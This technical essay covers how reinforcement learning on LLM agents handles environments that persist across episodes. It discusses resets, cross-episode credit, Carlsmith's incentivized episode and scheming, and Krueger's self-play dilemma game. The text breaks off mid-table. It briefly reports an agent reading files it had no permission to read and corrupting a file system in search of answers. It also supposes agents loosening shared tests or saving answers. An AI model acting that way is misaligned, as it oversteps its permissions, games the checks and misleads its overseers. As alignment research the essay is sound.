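# Persistent environments and chained tasks in agent training: when does reward reach across episodes?

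## Rollouts, episodes and what can carry over between them

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and a training algorithm makes behavior that scored well more likely. Developers use this method to turn language models into agents, which work in a software environment by reading files, running commands and calling tools until they finish a task or run out of time. A rollout is one run of the model through a task. Developers record it so they can score it and train on it.

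Each rollout usually gets a fresh copy of its environment, but sometimes part of the environment carries over, such as a code repository, a database, a file of notes or a list of remaining tasks. An action in one rollout can then raise or lower the reward of a later rollout. Whether training favours such actions depends on which rewards the algorithm assigns to which actions, so it may favour them in one set-up and not in another, even if both use the same persistent repository.

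### One training step

In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters to repair faulty software. Each training step begins with 16 tasks. A task consists of a snapshot of a repository, a description of a problem in it, and tests that a correct repair should pass. The system starts eight sandboxes for each task, so 128 run in parallel. Each sandbox is an isolated workspace with its own copy of the repository and the packages it needs. In each one, the model reads code and issues commands, using the output of each command to decide on the next, for at most 300 seconds. A rule-based scorer then assigns a reward to each of the 128 attempts. The algorithm uses those rewards to update the model's weights once, and the next step starts with 16 other tasks.

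One pass through 1,600 tasks therefore makes 100 updates. This raised the score of one 7-billion-parameter model from 7.0 to 11.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 hand-checked repair tasks. Yuan and colleagues measured about 90 seconds to prepare a fresh workspace using an ordinary container (an isolated workspace that shares the host machine's operating system kernel) and about 23 seconds using their own substitute.

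Companies run the same loop at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit of the platform serves about three million sandboxes a day, and a single job can request up to 32,000 at once.

Engineers often call these workspaces "persistent" or "stateful", usually meaning that state persists within a rollout. If the agent installs a package or starts a web server, the package is still installed, or the server still running, when it issues its next command. In the training recipe of *Rufus-Air* (2026), for instance, each coding rollout uses a single sandbox of its own from start to finish. The terms can mislead, because most of these systems exist partly to prevent state from carrying over from one rollout to the next.

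### From scores to an update

The usual algorithms belong to the policy gradient family, which makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward credited to them. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model considered as a rule for choosing actions.) Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey, give the basic form, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

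$$
g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid s_0)
$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and g is the direction in which the algorithm moves them, an estimate of the direction that raises average reward fastest. On the right, s₀ is the start state, which for an agent means the task description and the condition of the environment when the rollout begins. N is the number of rollouts from s₀, and τᵢ is what the model did in the i-th rollout. π is the probability that the model, with its current weights, would produce τᵢ, and the last factor, which begins with ∇, is the direction of weight change that makes τᵢ more probable. Training averages g over all the start states it uses.

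The difference in the first pair of brackets is called the advantage. R is the reward credited to the rollout, and b is the baseline reward it is compared with. The update makes the rollout's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction makes the update stronger.

Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. PPO, for years the standard choice for language models, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from a given state. GRPO has no critic and instead uses a group baseline, the average reward of several rollouts of the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts at a repair pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The baseline is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard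 deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which gives roughly 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that training step. The comparison also assumes that all eight attempts began in the same state, since otherwise an attempt could get a higher advantage because of a lucky start rather than better actions.

An agent takes many steps in a rollout and may receive rewards along the way. Zhang and colleagues' objective for this case adds up the rewards from step 0 to step T − 1, discounting later ones, where T is the length of the rollout. A command near the beginning can therefore get credit for a test that passes at the end. This is own-episode reward, meaning that an action gets credit only for rewards from its own rollout.

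The standard formula takes the start state s₀ as given, even if an earlier rollout shaped it. It raises or lowers the probability of what the model did from s₀ onward, and has no term for the rollout that produced s₀. If the model's behaviour influences which start states come up, the distribution of s₀ also depends on θ, and the full gradient of long-run average reward needs an extra term that the standard formula omits. Developers who want an earlier action to earn credit for a later success can add the later reward to the earlier rollout's R. This is one form of cross-episode credit, which covers any rule under which reward from a later rollout changes the update for an earlier one.

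### What can outlast a rollout

Carryover is any change made in one rollout that is still there when another rollout runs. A reset, which restores the environment to a fixed start state before a rollout, is supposed to remove it. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents' performance, requires every environment to support resetting because agents create files, install packages and edit repositories. Without a reset, later tasks may inherit hidden state, making the results depend on the order of the tasks.

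How much a reset restores depends on how engineers do it. They commonly destroy the container and start another from the same image, the read-only template that holds the operating system files, packages and repository.

| What a rollout can change | Does a fresh container restore it? |
|---|---|
| Files and packages inside the container | Yes |
| Running processes and their memory | Yes, the old ones end with the container |
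| Files on an attached volume or a shared host directory | No |
| Accounts and databases | Only if their data lie inside the container |
| Remote services, such as an issue tracker or a mail server | No |
| Written notes, memories and skill libraries | Only if they lie inside the container |
| The queue of coming tasks | No, if the training program holds it |

The first three rows follow from how containers store data. In Docker, the most widely used container software, files that a program writes inside a container go to a thin writable layer and are deleted with the container, according to the documentation page *Storage*. Data outlasts the container if it is kept in a volume, which is a storage area that Docker manages on the host, or in a host directory that an engineer has connected to the container. All of these look like ordinary folders from inside the container, so an agent that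 saves a file may be unable to tell whether the file will still be there in the next rollout.

Weaker resets leave more behind. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, compared the available tools while building a system that recovers rollouts after crashes. The version-control program git can restore committed source code, but an agent also leaves untracked files, build products, installed packages and background processes. Their system captures the container's files and processes together, because a file snapshot or a process checkpoint alone would miss the other. Its guarantee applies only where the sandbox prevents writes to the outside, so it doesn't cover writable remote services or host-mounted volumes. The task queue is also out of the container's reach, because in their design the training program loads the task descriptions and runs on other machines.

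*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring a local workspace "cannot undo effects outside its boundary". For example, restoring a container does not unsend an email the agent has sent or reverse a change it made to a record on someone else's server.

Some carryover is deliberate. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes Voyager, an agent that builds and refines a library of skills as it interacts with its environment. Such a library is of little use if every reset erases it. DeepSeek also lets agents build training environments: an agent sets up a machine, the platform saves the disk, and later rollouts start from that disk. Tasks are chained in this way when the output of one session is the start state of others. The platform removes leftover build data before saving the disk so that reference answers aren't saved with the environment.

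Other carryover is accidental or nearly so. DeepSeek reuses containers for short jobs, such as running a single script, and promises only "best-effort cleanup" between them. Agents there have also damaged the underlying infrastructure. One agent, looking for answers in files it had no permission to read, tried to swap a protected file's contents into a file it could open. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down. Such damage can affect other rollouts on the same hardware, even when they appear to share nothing.

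### The intuitive and the incentivized episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch from a start state to a final state, and in agent training the word often means the same as "rollout". *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training to gain power later. The systems that worried Carlsmith have goals that extend past the end of the episode, so he needed a more exact definition and distinguished two concepts of an episode.

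The intuitive episode is the unit that developers choose to call an episode, usually one rollout with a score at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which an action's consequences can affect later training updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on what happens in August, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long. It may be much shorter, and developers have to look at the training algorithm to find its length.

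Carlsmith illustrates the gap with day-long episodes. Each day an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives collects 10 a day from the second day on, while an agent that always takes collects 1 a day.

Suppose first that training uses own-episode reward. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 for taking or 10 for giving. If yesterday's agent took, today's agent gets 1 for taking or 0 for giving. Taking earns 1 more in both cases, so on average a plain policy gradient pushes towards taking. Krueger and colleagues obtained this result with simple agents in 2020. The gift of 10 enters an update a day late, as part of the reward for whatever the next agent did. The incentivized episode here is one day, even though each day's action affects the next day.

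If the developers also credit each action with the next day's reward, then, all else equal, giving adds 10 to the credited total and taking adds 1, so the update pushes towards giving. The environment is unchanged, but the new crediting rule has extended the incentivized episode to two days.

A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the incentivized episode has ended. If training credits an action with reward from the next rollout, that rollout belongs to the incentivized episode, whatever the developers call it, just as the final test run belongs to the same episode as a coding agent's first command. Under the second rule, then, an agent that cares about tomorrow's reward does not have a beyond-episode goal, though concern for the day after tomorrow would still be beyond-episode.

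An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether training passed reward between episodes. A coding agent might leave careful notes for whoever works on the repository next because later successes were credited to the rollouts that wrote the notes, or because a grader rewarded documentation immediately, without anyone checking whether it helped. Carlsmith discusses a similar case, in which developers reward actions that look good for a company's long-term profit. He still counts long-term profit as a beyond-episode goal, because the updates respond to a forecast of the profit and not to the profit itself. Bootstrapping, which uses a critic's estimate in place of rewards not yet observed, is hard to classify under this rule, because the estimate is a forecast but has been fitted to rewards that followed similar actions earlier. Where the estimate includes reward from later rollouts, it seems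 fairest to count it as cross-episode credit.

A model can also learn a goal that extends beyond the episode even when training gives its actions no credit for reward in later episodes. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of getting gold coins over all time, because both goals can earn the same score. The length of the incentivized episode determines what training directly rewards, but not what other goals the model may learn.

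A commenter on the version that Carlsmith posted to the forum LessWrong disputes the definition, arguing that reward within an episode can push a model towards caring about later events, and that only consequences after the end of training are ruled out by definition. That objection concerns what the model ends up caring about. It is easier to check what training credits. For any environment that persists, this means checking what carries over between episodes and which episodes' rewards change the update to the earlier action.

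## An agent that plays against its own previous move

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built and ran a game much like Carlsmith's that is small enough to work out by hand. They were worried about systems that raise their scores by changing the inputs they will receive later. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. The researchers wanted to know which learning algorithms lead to the second kind of improvement when the designers intended only the first.

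### The game and its result

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version there is only one agent, and the other player is its own previous move. Each move is a complete episode, so a rollout consists of a single action. Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 at once and adds 1 to the reward for its next move:

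$$
R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1}=C] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t=C] - \tfrac{1}{2}
$$

Here $a_t$ is the current move and $a_{t-1}$ the one before. Each bracketed term equals 1 if that move was to cooperate (C) and 0 if it was to defect. The previous move is the start state, and it is the only thing that carries over. That leaves four possible rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
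| After defecting | −1/2 | −1 |
| After cooperating | +1/2 | 0 |

The reward for defecting is 1/2 higher in both rows. But an agent that always defects stays in the top left cell and gets −1/2 every time, while one that always cooperates stays in the bottom right cell and gets 0.

The agent could not observe its previous move. Its whole policy was one adjustable number, which set the probability of defecting and started, on average, at even odds. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method from 1992, and set the discount factor to 0, so that each action got credit only for the reward of its own move. The agents learned to defect, and cooperation almost never took hold. (Population-based training, which copies the better scorers in a group of agents, and Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, sometimes led to cooperation instead.)

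Krueger and colleagues counted defection as passing the test because they wanted an agent that ignores its effect on later moves. In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance. The game is designed so that an incentive to cooperate is present, but it stays hidden with plain REINFORCE.

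### Why the agent learns to defect

Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates. If p stays constant for a while, the previous move was also a cooperation with probability p, so the average reward is p − p/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2. Its slope in p is +1/2, so an algorithm that did gradient ascent on the long-run average reward would make the agent cooperate more.

The own-episode policy gradient estimates a different slope. It takes the start state as given, so it treats q, the fraction of moves that follow a cooperation, as fixed. The average reward is then q − p/2 − 1/2, and its slope in p is −1/2 for every q. The update therefore favours defection whether the history is good or bad.

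The two slopes differ by 1, which is the effect of p on q. Each update makes the agent do better from the start states it has just met but also makes the good start state rarer. On average, the reward falls during training from −1/4 at p = 1/2 towards −1/2 at p = 0, although every update is a correct estimate of the own-episode slope.

The same split applies to any environment that carries over. Write $d_\theta(s)$ for how often start state s comes up once a model with weights θ has been running for a long time, and $V_\theta(s)$ for the average reward of a rollout that begins there. The long-run average reward J is the sum of $d_\theta(s)V_\theta(s)$ over all start states. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

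$$
\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\nabla V_\theta(s)}_{\text{own-episode term}} + \underbrace{\sum_s V_\theta(s)\,\nabla d_\theta(s)}_{\text{start-state term}}
$$

The standard formula estimates the first sum, which is −1/2 in the game. Raising p makes the start state "after cooperating" more common and "after defecting" less common at the same rate. A rollout that starts after cooperating is worth exactly 1 more than one that starts after defecting, so the second sum is +1.

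Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues (2023), in *Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability*, derive the gradient in this form for systems that run without restarts, where the last state of one training period is the first state of the next. They want the full gradient, but the term for the states is difficult because it depends on how the environment responds to the policy, which the learner usually doesn't know. Their method works for systems such as queues and server networks, where theory already supplies a formula for how often each state occurs, but nobody has such a formula for a code repository.

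A second way to get the full gradient doesn't use that formula. As Comte and colleagues note, the usual method credits each action with an estimate of all the rewards that follow from it, including those in later states. In the game, cooperating then counts for −1/2 now and +1 on the next move, for a total of +1/2 again. So training can include the start-state term as credit for the later reward, even if the code has no explicit term for start states.

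The omission is easy to make by accident. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) discusses a version within an ordinary discounted episode, suggesting that if one drops a particular discount factor from the textbook formula, the update reflects how the weights change the value of each state but doesn't properly account for how they change which states come up.

Statisticians study predictions that alter what they predict, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down the quickest road that it stops being the quickest. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of this field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call a model stable if it is the best one for the data it causes, and optimal if it does at least as well on that data as any other model would on the data that model would cause. In Krueger's game, always defecting is the stable policy, with an average of −1/2,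 and always cooperating is the optimal one, with 0. The optimal policy isn't stable here because an agent that has been cooperating gains 1/2 by defecting. If the environment responds smoothly enough, repeated retraining usually finds a stable model quickly. Finding the optimal one is much harder and requires knowing how the environment would respond to other models.

### Whether lucky start states reinforce cooperation

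Carlsmith gives roughly this account of why a policy gradient leads to defection, but raises a doubt in a footnote. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the previous day's agent gave it anything, and training updates it in proportion to how far the reward exceeds what it expected. On good days, the agent then gets more reward than it expected. If cooperative policies are the ones that reach good days, it seems that training might reinforce them more, at least at first. Carlsmith leaves the question open and wants someone to work through the details.

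Krueger's game has the right structure for this. At p = 1/2 the average reward is −0.25. Using that as the baseline gives these advantages:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| After defecting | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The first row shows the effect Carlsmith worries about. When the agent cooperates twice in a row, the second cooperation has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Defecting twice in a row also pushes the agent towards cooperation, by making defection less likely. All four cells are equally common at p = 1/2, so half of all single updates push towards cooperation. But the other half push three times as hard towards defection, so on average the agent moves towards defection.

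A lucky start adds 0.5 to the advantage of both actions, and an unlucky start subtracts 0.5 from both. Without these amounts, the advantages in each row are +0.25 for defecting and −0.25 for cooperating. The probabilities of the two actions must add up to 1, so training can't make both more likely, and a bonus that both receive has no effect on either on average. That leaves the 1/2 by which defecting beats cooperating from the same start.

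The result is the same when good starts are common. At p = 0.9 the agent has usually just cooperated, and the baseline is −0.05. Cooperating after a cooperation is by far the most frequent event, and it has an advantage of +0.05. But averaged over both starts, cooperating has an advantage of −0.05 and defecting has one of +0.45, so the gap is still 1/2.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. One can split any advantage into the part due to the start state, V(s) − b, and the part due to what the agent did from there. The first part is the luck. Its average contribution to the update from a given start state is

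$$
\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\bigl(V(s)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \bigl(V(s)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = 0
$$

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. In this step V(s) is just a number, the value that the start state happens to have. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same identity to show that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. Start-state luck is a quantity of exactly that kind. It makes individual updates noisier, which is a good reason to subtract as much of it as possible, but it doesn't point them anywhere.

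The result also holds for each rollout separately, whether or not the agent has reached a steady state or knows its last move. An agent that could see the start state would have one probability of cooperating after a cooperation and another after a defection, and training would lower both.

A similar doubt came up four years before Carlsmith's report, in the comments on a forum post by Wei Dai about training systems to make predictions. A commenter named Ofer proposed an artificial algorithm that randomizes the model's weights after every failed episode and leaves them unchanged after every success, and argued that it would end up with a model that succeeds in all future episodes. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, replied that gradient descent should behave differently, since the gradient for a single episode moves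 the model away from anything that worsens that episode to improve later ones. Ofer agreed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added that most commonly used algorithms optimize performance within an episode "treating episode initial conditions as fixed".

Both of them are right. Krueger's game shows this if success means a reward of at least 0 and each model either always cooperates or always defects. Under Ofer's algorithm, a defector may succeed once, after a cooperation, but its next reward is −1/2, so the algorithm wipes it. A cooperator that starts after a cooperation gets 0 every time, so it is never wiped. Like REINFORCE, the algorithm uses only the current episode's reward, yet it ends with a cooperator. So checking that an algorithm never uses later rewards isn't enough. The cancellation is a property of the policy gradient, which compares actions from the same start, and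 Ofer's algorithm doesn't do this.

### When the cancellation holds

Even for a policy gradient, the luck cancels out only if the actions come from the current policy, each action gets credit only for its own rollout's reward, and no action can affect the baseline its reward is compared with.

The sum above weights each action by its probability under the current policy. If an older version of the model produced the data, the weights are the older model's and the sum generally isn't zero. For example, a policy that now cooperates half the time might be trained on moves recorded when it cooperated 90% of the time, with the current policy's long-run average reward of −0.25 as the baseline. In 81 of every 100 recorded moves, the agent cooperates after having cooperated on the previous move, and each of these moves has an advantage of +0.25. They outweigh the other 19, so the average update raises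 the probability of cooperating, whereas fresh data would have lowered it about four times as strongly.

That is the effect Carlsmith feared, but it arises without the update crediting the earlier move with the later reward. Most of the recorded rewards beat the baseline, so training favours whatever the older policy did more often than the current one does, and the older policy's cooperation also supplied the good starts. If the baseline is the average reward of the recorded moves, −0.05, instead of −0.25, the same data push towards defection again. Only the actions need to come from the current policy. A start state left by an old policy does no harm, because the luck cancels for any start state as long as the current policy acts in it.

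Developers routinely break this condition. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) notes that PPO typically makes several updates with each batch of rollouts, so only the first uses fresh data. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026), developers also store rollouts for reuse, run generation separately from training, and avoid regenerating rollouts after each update to save compute. In principle, they can correct the mismatch by weighting each rollout by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the model that generated it. Applying the full weight to the whole rollout corrects the average update, but Cao and colleagues note that the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with the number of steps, which makes them impractical for language models. Some methods therefore cap the weights, and *Tapered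 Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that in such a method the baseline does change the average update. In most training runs the data lag by a few updates, and the policy changes much less in that time than from 0.9 to 0.5, so the effect of luck on the average update is presumably small, though it isn't guaranteed to be zero as it is with fresh data.

The second condition, own-episode reward, is the one developers are most likely to change on purpose, as in the version of Carlsmith's example that also credits the next day's reward.

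The third concerns the baseline. *KL for a KL* (2026) states the standard requirement that the baseline be independent of the sampled action. An average of earlier rewards meets this requirement because the current move can't change them. A critic's estimate made from the start state alone also meets it. An average that includes the next move's reward does not, because cooperating now raises that reward, which raises the baseline against which the cooperation is compared in training.

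A baseline that differs by action also fails, and one reading of Carlsmith's footnote contains an example. He supposes that good and bad days are equally likely, which gives an expected reward of 5 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. With the single average of 5.5 as the baseline, defecting has an average advantage of +0.5 and cooperating −0.5. If training instead compared cooperation with 5 and defection with 6, every good day would give an advantage of +5 and every bad day −5, whatever the agent did, so the average advantage of each action would be zero. Luck would still not favour cooperation, but the pressure to defect would be gone.

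### An effect without an incentive

Krueger and colleagues note that an agent may still change later rollouts incidentally, even when training gives it no incentive to do so. Hiding the incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour or create an incentive to leave things as they are.

They also varied β, the immediate effect of cooperating on reward, which is −1/2 in the main version of the game. The own-episode slope is β, and the long-run slope is 1 + β. If β is positive, cooperating raises reward immediately, so plain REINFORCE should teach the agent to cooperate. Every later move then benefits too, even though the updates never include later rewards. If β is zero, the average update is zero and the agent's tendency to cooperate changes only through noise, so the updates don't systematically push an initially cooperative agent to stop cooperating.

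Old habits can also last a long time when they do reduce reward. The average change in the policy's single parameter is proportional to p(1 − p), because an agent that nearly always cooperates seldom tries defecting and so seldom learns that it earns more. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an update after each move, p takes about 270 updates at this average rate to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and about 2,160 to fall from 0.99 to 0.5. A language model starts agent training with habits from earlier training, some of which it may follow almost every time.

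In the discussion under Dai's post, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that an agent might learn to look beyond the episode simply because such agents are simpler or easier for training to find. He considered this especially natural where the boundary is messy, as when actions in one episode can influence later ones. Dai doubted it would happen in the systems he had in mind, since gradient descent should keep reducing any foresight that lowers reward in the current episode. Krueger's game supports Dai when foresight gives up a reward of 1/2 on each move. But as that amount approaches zero, so does the training pressure against foresight, and Hubinger's possibility becomes harder to dismiss.

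### A repository that is never reset

The one-number policy could instead be a coding agent that works through a long series of tasks in one repository, which isn't reset between tasks. Each rollout ends with a test run that passes or fails. Before finishing, the agent can clean up, for example by removing debugging code and writing down how to run the tests. Suppose the time this takes lowers the current rollout's chance of passing from 50% to 48%, but the cleaner repository raises the next rollout's chance by 10 percentage points. The long-run slope is +0.08, but the own-episode slope is −0.02. If the three conditions hold, a policy gradient trains the agent not to clean up.

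Training only weakly discourages a habit that lowers the pass rate by 2 points. Pass-or-fail scores are noisy, and with pass rates near 50% it takes about 1,250 rollouts with the habit and 1,250 without it before a 2-point difference is as large as its standard error. Yuan and colleagues' run on 1,600 repair tasks had 12,800 rollouts in total. The habit could survive a run of that size largely unchanged, and whether the trained agent cleans up may depend mainly on whether it did so before training.

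Unlike the agent in the game, a coding agent can read the repository, and its changes may last for hundreds of rollouts. Neither difference restores the missing term. The luck still cancels, separately for each condition the repository might be in, and if training ignores effects on later rollouts, a change earns no credit for them whether it affects one or a hundred. A group baseline makes the cancellation easy to arrange. The developers copy the repository in its present condition, start all eight attempts from identical copies, and keep one of the results for the next task. A well-kept repository then helps all eight attempts equally, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

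Carryover can still change what the model learns from later rollouts. If earlier work has made a task so easy that all eight attempts pass, the model learns nothing from it. Some shortcuts are also rewarded immediately. For example, an agent that loosens a shared test configuration so that its own change passes is rewarded in that same rollout, and every later rollout inherits the looser tests.

A file of saved answers is different because writing it helps only later attempts, so the attempt that writes it earns no own-episode reward for doing so. An attempt that copies from the file does earn reward, so training reinforces reading the file but not writing it. In the game, one number controls one choice, but a language model uses the same weights for reading and writing, so training it to look for saved answers might also make it more inclined to save some. The derivation doesn't rule this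 out, because it shows only that the later success isn't credited to the act of writing.

In a shared repository, own-episode reward also depends on when the scoring happens. If the tests run before the next rollout begins, later work can't affect the score. If the developers instead score a repair by whether the fault returns within a week, other rollouts can break the repair in that time as they edit the same code. An agent that leaves clear notes makes this less likely and so raises its own expected score, which means the incentivized episode now lasts a week.

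## The same game under selection between models and under Q-learning

Krueger and colleagues also ran the game with the same rewards but other learning methods. Some of the agents learned to cooperate, even in runs where no action got credit for a later reward.

### Copying the best of many learners

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel, each with its own weights and settings, such as the learning rate. In this experiment, each learner also has its own copy of the game, which stores that learner's previous move. After a fixed number of moves, called the interval, the method scores every learner, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the settings. This is a form of outer selection, which means choosing among trained models, checkpoints or settings by their results, in addition to the gradient updates. SAGE, a method for training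 agents on pairs of app tasks, uses a simpler form by choosing the best checkpoint from a single run.

Krueger and colleagues still trained each learner with plain REINFORCE on the reward of its current move alone, and scored it for selection by its reward on the last move of the interval. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 with intervals of different lengths. In large populations with short intervals, the learners often cooperated more than they defected. The same pattern appeared in a companion test, where a model predicted two numbers and a deliberately bad guess at one made the other easier to predict on the next step.

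REINFORCE compares two actions taken from the same start state, whereas selection compares two learners, each starting from the state its own last move left. If the interval is two moves or more, a learner's last two moves come from nearly the same policy, so a learner that cooperates with probability p scores p/2 − 1/2 on average. This is the long-run average reward, which rises with p. The selection score therefore includes the start-state term that the own-episode policy gradient omits.

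A score based on one reward is noisy, though. The highest reward, +1/2, goes to a learner that cooperated and then defected, and the lowest, −1, to one that defected and then cooperated. Both sequences have probability p(1 − p), so neither reward shows which learners are more cooperative. With random starting policies, about a fifth of the learners get each of these extreme rewards at first, and selection is close to random. As each learner comes to favor one move, the extremes become rarer. Selection then depends more on the learners that made the same move twice, which score 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting.

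By then REINFORCE has pushed most learners towards defection, so the result depends on whether any strong cooperators are left. The most cooperative of 10 learners typically starts with a cooperation probability of about 82%, compared with about 96% for the most cooperative of 1,000, and REINFORCE takes much longer to bring down the higher probability. Krueger and colleagues likewise attribute the effect of population size to outliers that survive and spread. A shorter interval between rounds of copying also helps cooperation, because REINFORCE makes fewer updates in between.

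To find out what selection was responding to, they replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the interval. This led to cooperation only when the interval was longer than one move. Population-based training led to some cooperation even with an interval of one move, when the score can't include any later benefit. They attribute this to a correlation between moves, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on its previous move too, and so tends to have a better start state.

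### Five agents with selection after every move

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that don't learn and always repeat the same move. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. After every move, a copy of the best agent replaces the worst agent and inherits that agent's start state. If agents tie, any of them may be chosen.

| Move | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copy made after the move |
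|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 2 |
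| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No difference to select on |

The cycle ends after the second copy, where Krueger and colleagues stop their account and write that it repeats. On move 3, both defectors follow a defection and score −1/2, so a cooperator replaces one of them. Defection never spreads beyond two agents and is gone by move 6. This supports the paper's conclusion more strongly than a repeating cycle would.

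In this example, selection after every move preserves cooperation but can't start it. If all five agents defect and one switches to cooperating, it scores −1 on its first move and a defector replaces it at once. If selection came after every two moves, the cooperator would make a second move before being scored, get 0 when the others get −1/2, and spread.

### Q-learning and the company an action keeps

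Q-learning estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, rather than adjusting the probabilities of actions directly. In this experiment, each estimate was the average reward over all the moves on which the agent had taken that action. The discount factor was again 0, so later rewards didn't count. The agent chose at random on 10% of moves so that it would keep trying both actions.

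If good and bad start states were equally common for both actions, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that usually takes the action with the higher value tends to repeat itself. Most of its cooperations then follow a cooperation, and most of its defections follow a defection. Let f be the share of cooperations that follow a cooperation, and g the share of defections that do. The average reward is f − 1 for cooperating and g − 1/2 for defecting, so

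$$
Q(D) - Q(C) = \tfrac{1}{2} - (f - g)
$$

Cooperating becomes as valuable as defecting when f exceeds g by 50 percentage points. Of Krueger and colleagues' 30 agents, each trained in a separate run, 10 cooperated most of the time and 20 learned to defect. In the 10 cooperative runs, the values of both actions stayed near −0.07, which implies that about 93% of cooperations followed a cooperation, but only about 43% of defections did. The implied overall cooperation rate is 86%, which fits the 80 to 90% in the plotted runs.

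Even this result needed a special initialization, without which every agent learned to defect. Each agent started with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −1/2, and its first start state was set to "after cooperating". It therefore began with a low estimate for defecting and in a state that favored cooperating.

The cooperating agents kept changing their policies. If an agent cooperated on 95% of its moves for long enough, its value for defecting would approach 0.45 and its value for cooperating −0.05, so it would switch to defecting. After the first defection, each further one earns −1/2, which lowers the agent's value for defecting until it switches back. Krueger and colleagues saw this balance last for 50,000 moves but did not prove that it lasts forever.

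In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners of this kind in environments that respond to the learner's policy. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its random exploration fades toward zero without ever stopping, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. One of their examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize alone. Multiplying the rewards in Krueger's game by 10 and adding 10 gives the rewards in their version, with the previous move taking the place of the prediction. The only ratifiable policy there is equivalent to always defecting. Krueger's agents kept exploring at a constant rate, so the theorem doesn't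 strictly cover them, but it also gives a reason to expect that lasting cooperation would take the form of switching.

Carlsmith compares the policy gradient to causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that repeating actions that high rewards have followed amounts to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for. The Q-learner's average for cooperating includes good start states that the current cooperation didn't cause.

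### Two old policies in one batch

A policy gradient can pick up the same correlation if it trains on moves from several older policies. Suppose one old policy cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%. Each has played for a long time in its own persistent copy of the game, and the training batch contains 100 moves from each.

| Move and reward | From the 90% policy | From the 10% policy | Together |
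|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after cooperating, 0 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
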